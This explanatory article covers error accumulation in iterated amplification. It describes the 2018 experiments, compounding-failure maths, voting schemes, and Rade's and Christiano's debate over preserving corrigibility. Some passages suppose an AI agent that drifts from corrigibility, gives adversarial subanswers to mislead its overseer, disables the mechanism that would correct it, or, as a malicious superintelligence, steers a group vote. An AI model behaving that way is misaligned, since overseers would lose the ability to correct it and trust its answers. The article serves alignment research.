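# Error accumulation and drift in iterated amplification

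## What is repeated in iterated amplification, and how can a round go wrong?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks too complex for a person to carry out or judge. Each round has two steps. In the amplification step, an overseer answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, which takes longer than asking the model alone but gives better answers. In the distillation step, the developers train a new, fast model to reproduce those answers. The new model then becomes the overseer's assistant for the next round.

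Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed iterated amplification in essays from 2016 onwards and tested it in experiments at OpenAI in 2018. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists it, as IDA (iterated distillation and amplification), among the techniques for making AI systems do what people intend, and examines whether such techniques tend to fail in the same ways. A risk particular to IDA is that mistakes can pass from one round to the next, because each round's teacher includes the model trained in the previous round. Much of the method's safety depends on whether these mistakes die out or build up over many rounds.

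### The loop

Machine learning needs a training signal that measures how well the system is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image. Neither method works for designing a city's transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge the result. Developers then tend to use a proxy, an easily measured quantity that usually tracks what they want. If the proxy is user satisfaction, a system strongly optimized to raise it may learn to keep up false appearances.

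Iterated amplification builds a training signal out of smaller judgments that people can make. A human expert H receives a question, asks copies of the model X a fixed number of helpful subquestions, one at a time, and then decides on a final answer. H and the copies of X together make up the amplified system, Amplifyᴴ(X). X is then trained by supervised learning to predict the amplified system's final answer from the question alone. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines Amp(M) as a human answering with access to a model M, and describes the scheme as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

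At first X answers at random, so the amplified system is only as good as H working alone, and X learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. The collaboration can be inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues hope that X eventually approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would have answered. Hubinger describes the ideal limit as an enormous tree of humans consulting one another, and notes that training reaches it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited time. Any real run stops short of that limit and relies on imperfect copies along the way.

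### One question through two rounds

This example is invented, but the 2018 experiments used the same type of task. The permutation σ rearranges the numbers 1 to 8. It sends 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 5 and 5 to 1. One application is written σ(1) = 4, and σ⁵(1) is the place where 1 ends up after five. H can look up a single application, and knows that an even number of applications can be split into two equal parts, and an odd number into two equal parts plus one more application.

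Questions in round one involve two or three applications of σ. To find σ²(1), H looks up 1 → 4 and 4 → 7 and answers 7. To find σ²(7), H looks up 7 → 2 and 2 → 6 and answers 6. H doesn't need X's help here, so it doesn't matter that X starts out random. After training on many such questions, X gives the answers in one step.

In round two, H has to compute σ⁵(1). Since 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, H asks X for σ²(1) and gets 7, asks X for σ²(7) and gets 6, then looks up σ(6) and answers 3. The pair "σ⁵(1): 3" goes into the training data. After distillation, X outputs 3 directly, and in round three H can compute σ¹⁰ or σ¹¹ with two calls to X.

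Now suppose X has a flaw after round one and answers 2 when asked for σ²(7). H looks up σ(2), which is 6, and answers 6. Round two then trains X on 6 as the correct value of σ⁵(1), and every later question that relies on that value also goes wrong. H made no mistake and could have caught the error by doing all five look-ups, but the method is meant to spare H that work.

In practice, the rounds overlap. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes at the same time: one recorded H's decisions, one trained a second model, H′, to predict those decisions, one used H′ in place of H to produce question-and-answer pairs, and one trained X on the pairs. H′ saves H a lot of time, but it adds a second imitation to the loop and needs continual retraining because the subanswers it receives change as X changes.

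### The experiments of 2018

In the experiments, a hand-coded program took the place of the human, H, on five puzzles with known answers. Christiano and Amodei explained in OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), that a real human would have introduced complications and that tasks beyond human scale were too hard for a prototype.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
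|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x land after k applications of a rule? | Half the applications, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Union find | What label does the tree containing x carry? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask from there | 20,000 |
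| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y in a network? | Find the first step, then ask the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model by supervised learning on the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, although X never saw a true answer to the questions it was learning. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples. The paper describes amplification as using tens of thousands of decomposition examples, but its table lists fewer than 10,000 for two of the five tasks. Amplification took about twice the computation per question, because each training answer required between three and ten calls to X and as many to H′.

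In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy on the permutation task separately for each recursion depth, meaning the number of times a question must split before only look-ups remain. Squares and cubes have the lowest depth, and powers from 32 to 63 have the highest. At any given depth, X was less accurate than the amplified system because X only imitates it. The amplified system was slightly less accurate than X at the depth below, because it needs several correct answers from X to produce one of its own. Accuracy therefore fell twice at each level, once in distillation and once in amplification. Over five levels the loss was small enough for X to keep pace with supervised learning. How the loss would grow over fifty levels depends on how many subanswers each answer needs.

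Some features of the set-up also held errors down. The amplified system used an average of X over its last 1,000 training batches instead of the newest version, which seemed in early trials to make training more stable. In the shortest-path task, the program checked whether the first step X proposed was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it was not. Permutation powering had no such check, and wrong numbers in that task can't be recognized by their appearance.

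Christiano and colleagues acknowledged three simplifications in their experiments. A program split the questions perfectly, so the results don't show whether people can split real ones. The tasks had checkable answers, which the intended uses will lack. They also trained X by imitation, but expected many important applications to train it against a learned reward.

The simplification that matters most for errors is in the choice of training questions. These must cover the questions the developers care about and every subquestion that comes up in answering them, because X's answers to unfamiliar kinds of question are little better than guesses, and H will use them anyway. Even the permutation task required some care. If the experimenters had drawn the number of applications evenly from 2 to 63, about 3% of the questions would have been squares and cubes, which all the other answers depend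 on. Instead, they gave each doubling of the range (2 to 3, 4 to 7, and so on up to 32 to 63) an equal share of the questions. For a transit system, nobody can list the subquestions in advance, and the paper leaves the AI system's designer to construct a suitable set.

### What a winner does for Go

The system most similar to iterated amplification is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search of 1,600 steps uses the network to look ahead and choose better moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's choice directly. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano called the program a proof of concept for iterated amplification, with the search as the amplification step.

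The comparison with AlphaGo Zero raises the question of how a self-trained player avoids drifting into nonsense. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, distinguished how well a player steers the game from whether it is steering towards a win. A network that overrates certain bad positions will lead the search to them. But the search also looks beyond those positions, finds the later ones worse than predicted, and corrects the estimate. Retraining then loses a little of this improvement, because the network only approximates the search, but the next search gains more than was lost. On this view, distillation can be imperfect as long as the next amplification step repairs the damage.

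In Go, the network's errors can be corrected from outside because the rules determine the winner. Someone wins a simulated game even if both sides play random moves, as a commenter noted in the discussion beneath *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. The amplified system has no such outside standard. Its only standard for a good answer is how H combines the subanswers, which for most real questions involves weighing values as well as facts. If a subanswer is slanted, H combines it in good faith, and the slanted result becomes the standard for the next round. Christiano agreed in that discussion that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the reason for running the experiments.

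The answers to the smallest questions are anchored because H gives them without help from X and, in the 2018 tasks, the look-ups always returned the truth. An error in answering a larger question can be caught only if H notices that the sub-answers don't fit together. The experiments showed that training can remain stable without an outside score, which had been in real doubt, but they replaced H with a program that combined answers correctly by construction. They could not test whether a human's way of combining answers would shift from round to round.

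### Three kinds of error

A round can go wrong in ways that look alike from the outside but need different treatment. The examples below all use the paper's comparison of two transit system designs, but the specific failures are invented for illustration.

A *random failure* is a bad answer that would usually not recur if the question were asked again. For example, one copy of X might drop a zero from the cost of a tram line when nine other copies would have got it right. The remedy is to ask several copies the same question and let them compare answers or vote, which Christiano calls reliability amplification.

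A *systematic failure* is a bad answer that nearly every copy gives to a particular input. Suppose X always takes the layout of a risk table in a consultant's report as proof that the risks are low. Ten copies will agree, and a vote will only make the error look more certain. An input like this counts as an attack whether or not anyone designed it. The remedy, which Christiano calls security amplification, is to make such inputs harder to find, for instance by splitting the report into pieces so that no copy receives all of it. Distillation can turn a random failure into a systematic one. If a dropped zero gets into the training data and X learns the error, every copy in the next round will repeat it.

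*Value drift* is a gradual change, over rounds, in what the system aims at or judges good. Suppose the overseer cares about people who travel home late at night, but their needs are hard to quantify, and in each round the measurable subanswers count slightly more in the final judgment. No one gives a plainly wrong answer in any round, but after twenty rounds the preferred designs have no night service. Voting would not have helped because the copies agree with one another, and splitting up the inputs would not have helped because they were all harmless.

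Christiano relies on the system's attitude to correction to guard against drift. In his essay *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps its makers find out whether they built the right system and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions and clarify what they want, leaves them in effective control of their resources, and makes sure all this continues. Others have often used the word for narrower behaviour, such as letting people press an off-switch. Hubinger more briefly describes a corrigible system as one that tolerates, or even assists in, corrections, safeguards and improvements. A corrigible transit planner would tell the overseer that night riders were getting less weight than before and ask whether that was intended.

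Christiano hopes that the amplified system will keep correcting its own drift unless the drift grows large enough to destroy its corrigibility. He grants in *Corrigibility* that a system that has learned to be corrigible can still fail by chance or on unlucky inputs, so self-correction cannot replace the defences against random and systematic failure.

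## How fast do small errors grow when nothing corrects them?

An amplification step makes one answer depend on many others, so mistakes can occur in more places. Christiano examined this effect in a 2016 essay on reliability. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and a benign policy is, roughly, one aligned with the person it serves. He calls an agent ε-close to a benign policy if some benign distribution over policies is within total variation distance ε of the agent. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if a benign agent would never leak a password, an agent ε-close to it leaks the password with probability at most ε.

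Christiano interprets this definition as a mixture in which the agent follows an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial one with probability ε. The adversarial policy is a worst-case assumption, since most real failures are milder. The definition suits random failures best. A model that always mishandles one particular input may fail on very few questions overall, but its failure rate on that input is 1, so a small ε doesn't describe its behavior there.

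### The naive recursion

Suppose that the overseer makes N calls to the current model while answering a question, that each call goes wrong independently with probability ε, and that a single bad call spoils the answer. The answer is good only if all N calls are good, so the failure rate of the amplified system is

1 − (1 − ε)^N,

which is close to Nε when Nε is small. Ten calls that each fail 1% of the time produce a bad answer 9.6% of the time. If the next model copies the amplified system exactly, it enters the next round with that higher rate, and after t rounds the failure rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^(N^t). Christiano warned that it could quickly approach 1 even from an exponentially small start.

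Distillation adds errors of its own. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong criticizes other parts of the method and has no real objection to distillation, but he notes that it could introduce small amounts of noise and error. If the new model departs from the amplified system with probability δ, each round takes the failure rate from ε to about Nε + δ.

The table below is an illustration with invented numbers. N is 10, and the first model fails once in a million calls.

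| Round | Failure rate, perfect distillation | Failure rate, δ = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.011% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 6 | 63% | over 99.9% |

With perfect distillation, a failure rate of one in a million grows to about one in ten after five rounds. If each round of distillation also adds an error δ of one in ten thousand, the fifth model fails on most questions. About nine-tenths of the error added by distillation comes from the first round, because the four later rounds multiply it by 10,000, while the fifth round's error isn't multiplied. A developer with a limited budget for careful training would do best to spend it on the early rounds.

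After five rounds, the model stands in for a tree of 100,000 calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 9.5%, and an overseer who ran the whole tree by hand would face the same chance. The risk of failure rises with the size of the job, so a first model that is a thousand times more reliable allows only three more rounds at the same risk.

### When one bad call doesn't spoil the answer

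In the permutation puzzles of 2018, one wrong call almost always makes the final answer wrong. A permutation never sends two numbers to the same place, so a wrong intermediate number leads to a wrong final one unless a second mistake cancels the first. In other questions, a single error can matter less. Suppose a transit planner uses the model to add up ten costs of €50 million each, and one copy drops a zero. The total falls from €500 million to €455 million, which may not change which design the planner chooses.

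If each answer depends on N calls and a bad call spoils the answer with probability q, failures multiply by about Nq per round instead of N. With ten calls, they grow if more than one bad call in ten spoils the answer, and shrink if fewer do. If q is 0.05, the inherited failure rate halves each round and the total settles at about 2δ, where δ is the rate of new failures per round. Small errors can therefore die out without a correction mechanism if most of them do little damage.

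Researchers have a similar dispute about language models. Yann LeCun argued in 2023 that if each token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong with probability e, a passage of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as the passage gets longer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also counts errors token by token, but it distinguishes tokens by how much distant text depends on them and argues that models stay coherent despite many small errors. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) derives a recursion in which the error at each step is a new error plus an inherited one. Each step has a factor measuring how much it can amplify a small disturbance in its input, and the product of these factors bounds the effect of an early error on the final answer. If the factors stay below 1, early errors fade. The derivation treats errors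 as small numerical disturbances, so it fits a slightly wrong cost estimate better than a false claim.

The adversarial policy in Christiano's definition could return the subanswer most likely to mislead H, such as a confident claim that the remaining subquestions don't need to be asked. For such failures, q is close to 1 unless the overseer can recognize them, perhaps by having several copies vote.

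### When subquestions drift away from the training data

The recursion also assumes that every call fails at the same rate. In practice, a bad subanswer can lead the overseer to ask a question that never came up in training, and the model is less reliable on such questions. Researchers in imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert, have studied this kind of compounding closely.

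*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains the central result, which Ross and Bagnell proved. If a learner departs from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. At each step there is a chance of up to ε that the learner leaves the expert's path. From then on it may be in situations it has never seen, so one early mistake can lead to nearly T more. The paper also gives a formula for the expected number of mistakes in an example by Kääriäinen, where each prediction builds on the one before. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

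Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains to copy the demonstrations.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert marks the right action in every situation the learner reached.
3. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

After enough repetitions, the extra cost falls to about uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures errors in the situations the learner reaches. If the expert can get back on track in a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still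 describes DAgger as a standard method for reducing compounding errors.

For amplification, T corresponds to the number of calls in the tree. In the example above, T is 100,000 and ε is one in a million, so Tε is 0.1, which matches the fifth row of the table. The naive recursion is therefore the favourable, linear case. If the subquestions drift and one bad call spoils the answer, failures grow faster than the table shows, and a remedy like DAgger would at best reduce them to the rates in the table.

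The 2018 experiments included something like DAgger, because H′, the model that imitates the overseer, kept retraining on the subanswers that the current X was producing. Getting reliable corrections is harder. A person playing a racing game can steer back from most parts of the track, but the expert in amplification is an overseer who relies on X, and X is least reliable on the unfamiliar questions where new training answers are most needed. Christiano's reply is that the overseer should split an unfamiliar question until the pieces are familiar. He agreed with a critic that this requires a guarantee about questions the developers can't yet sample, and called the problem hard, though easier than alignment as a whole.

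Guarantees like DAgger's also concern average performance. Christiano expects a model that keeps retraining on the strange inputs it meets to do well on average. He worries more about a rare failure in which the model disables the mechanism that would have corrected it. Average performance over many questions can look excellent even if one such failure occurs.

Later work has narrowed the conditions under which quadratic growth occurs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes this growth to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, and shows that querying the expert does not improve on plain copying in the worst case. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) finds that learners can beat the quadratic rate if they know in advance how each action changes the situation, but an overseer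 splitting an open-ended question does not know this.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that even plain copying can avoid a shortfall that grows quadratically with the length of the task. Their result requires training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to what the expert did, and a class of models that includes one behaving exactly like the expert. If the expert is deterministic and the learner uses the same rule at every step, the shortfall doesn't depend on the length of the task when the total reward at stake is fixed, and it grows linearly when the total reward grows with the number of steps. Using one rule helps because each demonstration tests it many times, so longer demonstrations make up for the longer exposure to mistakes. Quadratic growth returns if the learner needs a separate rule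 for each step. It can also return if the expert acts partly at random, unless the expert can recover from mistakes or a similar condition holds.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with experts trained by reinforcement learning. As the task got longer, the learner's shortfall stayed flat for the robot and shrank slightly in the Atari game. In simplified experiments with language generation, length again made little difference, though the results were more mixed.

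X uses one set of parameters for every question, but the other conditions are doubtful. Human overseers are not deterministic. X is also a fast model meant to compress the slower, stronger amplified system, so there may be no setting of its parameters that reproduces that system exactly. Foster and colleagues extend their guarantees to this case but leave a thorough study to others.

### Can distillation lower the failure rate?

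Distillation can remove errors as well as add them. A model that learns from many answers has to find patterns that fit most of them, and an occasional bad answer may fit no pattern. Leike, Sutskever, Wu and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from a weaker model, in language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and the strong models consistently outperformed their weak supervisor. Those students began with more ability than their teacher, but in iterated amplification the teacher is the stronger system, so the result does not show that X would outperform its teacher.

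In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn planned to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, introduce failures by the overseer, and see how they affected the overall failure rate. The project, which Christiano funded, was meant to find out whether amplification always needs a separate step to restore reliability.

Möhn's first report covered a tiny model trained on easy tasks by supervised learning with little data. He called one result encouraging: the model learned to be more reliable than the amplified system that was teaching it. By his account, the other results either confirmed his understanding of the code or were useless because of his own mistakes. He left AI alignment research in 2020, and his published documents include an analysis of how to convert the system to reinforcement learning but no results from doing so. His experiment shows that δ can be negative in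 a toy setting, but not how far the effect extends to harder tasks or many rounds.

There is a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning to help. Christiano pointed out that if the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward function changes by only 0.01, so the trained agent should still avoid very bad actions. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, a terrible action deserves 0 and a good one deserves 0.9. Even if the overseer, when it fails, gives the terrible action 1 and the good one 0, the expected rewards are 0.01 and 0.891, so the agent still learns to choose the good action. A model that imitates the overseer's full range of answers would instead learn to give the terrible one 1% of the time.

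Christiano cautioned that if training can't solve the learning problem precisely, the agent may keep some chance of making a bad decision, and the next amplification step will multiply that chance. He also noted that the human's own reliability limits how low the failure rate can go.

Averaging repeated judgments reduces only the errors that vary between them. An overseer's judgment of an answer can be modeled as the correct judgment plus a random error, which averages out to zero over repeated judgments, and a systematic error, which stays the same each time. Averaging n judgments shrinks the random error in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the systematic error unchanged. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites earlier work that makes the same distinction among language-model errors. Combining several samples helps with reasoning, where mistakes vary between attempts, but not with gaps in knowledge,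 where every sample tends to go wrong in a similar way.

Distillation can therefore change the mix of errors. If it removes most random failures in each round, the overall failure rate may fall at first while the systematic part keeps growing by a factor of Nq. A developer who tracked only the overall rate over a few rounds could conclude that the process was improving.

### Errors too small to notice

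In a 2018 critique, Luca Rade argued against iterated amplification based on errors of this persistent type. He assumed an overseer who behaves corrigibly without error, full protection against manipulative inputs, and voting that works as intended, but still concluded that training would fail to produce a corrigible system. He presented all five of his argument's premises as necessary for the failure, while allowing that a smaller set might be enough.

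His first premise is that training data will be scarce, because each round could take years of full-time work by many experts. H′ partly addresses this by letting a few thousand overseer decisions stand in for many more. It is unclear whether H′ would do the same for real questions, which are far more varied than the 2018 puzzles.

Another premise is that information is lost, because the overseer draws on memories the new model doesn't have access to. Training therefore ties her decisions to whatever information the model does have. Suppose she rejects a tram route because she remembers a flood there, and the route happens to be the longest on the list. The model may learn to reject long routes. Christiano regards this as a problem for machine learning in general. Rade disagrees, pointing out that a person can learn how another decides without access to their memories, by drawing information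 out of them as needed. The effect on later rounds depends on whether the missing information correlates with something the model does have access to. If it does, as in the tram example, it causes a systematic error; otherwise it acts as random noise, which training can average out.

Rade next argues that the model learns only corrigible behaviour, and never the concept behind it, so its behaviour may not hold up in circumstances unlike those of training. He adds that any model relies on rules of thumb about how actions lead to results, that these go out of date as the world changes, and that only an agent that had the concept could adapt. Christiano answered a related worry about extreme situations in the comments on his post *Prize for probable problems* (2018). He said that corrigibility would need to be easy enough to learn, which he thought probable but far from certain, and that other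 techniques would need to prevent catastrophic failures in unfamiliar situations, about which he was less confident.

The remaining premise is what Rade calls "hidden error amplification". Voting removes errors that a well-behaved copy can identify, but the copies cannot detect a slight distortion in their understanding of corrigibility because they all share it. In the next round, thousands of copies express the distortion in different ways, and distillation passes on all of these variations. Voting then keeps the system close to the distorted standard instead of the original one. Rade compares the result to a random walk in many dimensions, with thousands of extremely small steps in every round.

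The weakest part of Rade's argument is that the thousands of steps are hard to reconcile with the hidden error. If the copies' deviations are independent, distillation averages over them and most of them cancel. If the copies share a deviation, which is what keeps it hidden, they are repeating one step and not taking thousands. A random walk typically travels a distance proportional to the square root of its number of steps, so over twenty rounds, 20,000 steps would carry the system about 141 step-lengths, and 20 steps would carry it about 4.5. If the same missing information kept pulling the model in one direction, the distance would be the full 20,000 or 20. A persistent bias is therefore more dangerous than Rade's random walk, and his premise about information loss gives a reason to expect one.

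Rade's critique won no prize money, but Christiano's own list of obstacles that might defeat the approach includes errors that are "amplified by amplification" and hard to control. It also includes the possibility that amplification fails to preserve corrigibility. Rade's conclusion depends on nothing pulling the system back after it strays, whereas Christiano relies on corrigibility to do that.

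## Can copies of the agent vote random errors away?

Reliability amplification, Christiano's remedy for random failures, is an extra step in each round that makes the agent somewhat less capable but less likely to fail. He described it in the 2016 essay that introduced ε-close agents. It is modeled on fault-tolerant computing, in which a machine does a calculation three times and takes the majority result. This triples the computation, but the result is wrong only if at least two runs fail, so a failure rate of ε drops to about 3ε². An agent's decisions are harder to protect this way, because two good answers to the same question may be very different.

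### Three agents and one vote

For a single decision, the procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three agents, A, B and C, from the same distribution of policies.
2. Let them talk for a while, after which each proposes an action.
3. Hold an approval vote, in which each agent may approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Take the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

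If each agent is bad with probability 1%, independently of the others, the cases look like this:

| Bad agents | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | Every proposal is good |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on how well the two honest agents vote |
| Two or three | 0.03% | Assume the group fails |

The last case is rare, so the failure rate depends mainly on the middle one. Let h be the probability that the bad proposal wins when one agent is bad. The group then fails with probability about 3εh + 3ε². If the honest agents can't tell good proposals from bad, the choice among the three is effectively random and h is 1/3. The failure rate is then about ε, so the group does three times the work without becoming more reliable. If the honest agents do better than chance and h falls to 0.1, the failure rate drops to about 0.3ε. The group gets the full benefit of redundancy, a failure rate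 of about 3ε², only if h is close to zero.

The result also depends on how honest agents use their approvals. Suppose A and B propose sound tram routes and C proposes one that will bankrupt the city. If A and B each approve only their own route, the vote is a three-way tie and C's route wins a third of the time. If they approve both sound routes but not C's, C's route loses. But if they approve all three, C can approve only its own route, which then wins by three votes to two every time. The failure rate would then be about 3ε, which is worse than asking one agent.

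Christiano expected that repeating the procedure, with a group of three in place of each voter, could build up any real advantage at spotting good proposals. But this can take a very large number of agents. When h is 0.1, two layers with nine agents in total cut a small failure rate about tenfold. When h is 0.3, each layer removes only a tenth of the failures, so the same improvement takes 22 layers and about 31 billion agents.

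### When one decision leads to another

Most useful work consists of many decisions in a row, and voting on each one separately can leave one agent effectively in charge. Suppose three honest agents are planning a city's transport. A wants to buy land for a depot to serve a ring of tram lines, B wants a bus lane as the start of an express network, and C wants higher parking fees to pay for a metro. The depot wins the vote, but only A knows the plan behind it. If A makes a mistake in the second decision, B and C are poorly placed to overrule A because neither has a plan that starts from a depot. After the first vote, the group is therefore about as reliable as A alone.

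Christiano concluded that voting on a sequence of actions requires a stronger ability. The group must be able to develop a shared version of any private plan or line of thought that one agent could develop, and the shared version must serve the same purpose. He called this a "consensus" state. Any agent can then carry on if another fails. It would also be enough for any two agents to be able to build such a state together, provided that the third could settle a later dispute between them. A written plan might serve as the shared state, but it would have to include things that planners seldom write down, such as a hunch about which neighbourhoods will object.

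Christiano wrote the approval vote into the code for ALBA, an earlier form of iterated amplification. He then moved reliability from the list of things that "will fail" to the list of things that need improvement.

### What redundant computing takes for granted

Redundant computing relies on there being one right answer that all working machines agree on. Christiano gave an example where this condition fails. An agent picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Three copies will return three different answers about 97% of the time. If copies with good answers have no way to agree, nothing distinguishes the bad answer, and no procedure can push the failure rate below 1%. Christiano therefore has his agents talk before they vote, and he considered reliability amplification impossible without some assumption that honest agents can reach agreement.

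The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. A group of two friendly humans and one malicious superintelligence will probably reach the outcome the superintelligence wants, whatever the voting rule. Even if its own proposal never wins, it can tip the choice between the two honest proposals towards the one with a flaw that neither human can see. A group contains at least one bad agent with probability about 3ε, so it is more exposed to this influence than a single agent. If the bad agent is no cleverer than the others, the others can offset its influence by favouring the better proposal. Three copies of one model will often have roughly equal abilities, unless a bad copy has abilities that the good ones don't use.

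Ordinary redundancy requires extra machines but leaves each machine's task unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, each agent has to spend part of its time arguing and criticizing the others' proposals, which leaves less time for its own thinking. He wasn't sure this loss could be made up.

### Paying for reliability with capability

Reliability amplification therefore makes the agent weaker, and capability amplification, his name for the ordinary amplification step, makes it less reliable. Iterated amplification gets somewhere only if the two together leave the agent ahead. Christiano stated the condition with four quantities:

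- Δ′ is the capability gained in one step of capability amplification.
- R′ is the factor by which that step raises the failure rate.
- Δ is the capability lost in one step of reliability amplification.
- R is the factor by which that step lowers the failure rate.

The process makes progress if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Each side of the condition is an exchange rate between capability and reliability. Undoing the reliability loss from one capability step takes log R′ / log R reliability steps, which reduce capability by Δ × log R′ / log R. The condition holds when this reduction is less than Δ′.

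The following figures are invented for illustration. A capability step gains 1 unit of capability and makes failures ten times as common. A reliability step loses 0.3 units and halves the failure rate. Undoing the tenfold increase in failures takes log 10 / log 2, or about 3.32, reliability steps, which together lose 0.997 units. The net gain is about 0.003 units per round, so the agent would need roughly 300 rounds to gain 1 unit. If each reliability step lost 0.31 units instead, the agent would get weaker every round.

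The prospects are much better when voting reduces failures more than proportionally. Suppose honest agents always recognize each other, so that a vote changes ε to 3ε², and a capability step multiplies failures by ten. One of each gives 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε², which is an improvement whenever ε is below 1 in 300. If two capability steps are needed to make up for the ability lost in voting, ε must be below 1 in 30,000. Christiano argued that some such combination is almost guaranteed to work for small enough ε, an idea that threshold theorems for unreliable machines make precise. He thought a proportional reduction, from ε to some fraction of ε, was more likely, since real agents will not always reach agreement or catch a bad proposal. In that case success depends on the condition on exchange rates, which he called "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He added that the procedure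 must also be efficient enough to provide a training signal.

### Where a random failure would come from

In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned its assumption that the agent has only a small chance of failing on any given input. If there are questions on which each copy fails 90% of the time, a majority of three fails on them 97% of the time, so voting makes matters worse. Shah recognized that security amplification is meant to handle these questions. As he understood it, reliability amplification addresses the remaining risk that the agent stops being corrigible, regardless of what it has been asked.

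Shah found it odd that an agent's motives would go wrong by chance on any input, and it isn't clear why there would be no inputs that cause the change almost every time. One possible explanation is that the first agent sees only inputs so small that it is always corrigible, and that amplification preserves this. But then, as Shah pointed out, the agent is never incorrigible, so voting has no such failures to remove. He also asked whether reliability amplification would be redundant if techniques for improving worst-case behaviour worked perfectly.

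Part of the answer is that the human's own reliability sets a limit. A tired overseer might approve a bad plan once in a hundred times, whatever the plan is about. A model that imitates her would learn to make the same kind of mistake, but a second copy would probably not make it on the same plan. This explains random mistakes, but not a sudden change of motive unrelated to the input. Perfect worst-case techniques would make voting unnecessary, but Christiano was far from sure of getting them, which is a reason to want both.

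Experiments can help show how many failures are random, like a tired overseer's lapse. For example, a developer can ask one language model the same question many times and see whether the mistakes recur.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail beyond five or six disks. At one mistake per thousand moves, a single run at the full puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes.

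MAKER gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model made by OpenAI. A call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position that followed. The system sampled answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues modelled this as a race between the right answer, which each sample gives with probability p, and a single wrong one. With a required lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

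p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If p is 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of completing all the moves without a mistake, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a billion moves at the same error rate would need a lead of four. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since long, confused answers were more often wrong, and it completed the full run without errors.

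The calculation assumes that every move is equally hard and that mistakes on it are unrelated. Early trials supported this, as no move went wrong in both of two runs over the same 10,000 moves. The assumption held less well in the full run. When the researchers allowed long answers and repaired bad formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than the one or two that chance would explain. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these cases.

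Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In two of the paper's sample answers, both wrong, the copies misread disk 14 as being on top of a peg when it was at the bottom. Both copies then put disk 13 on that peg but recorded the new position differently, so MAKER, which counts only exact matches, treated their answers as separate candidates. If they had recorded the position the same way, the vote would have been closer. The right answer won, and its lead grew with further samples.

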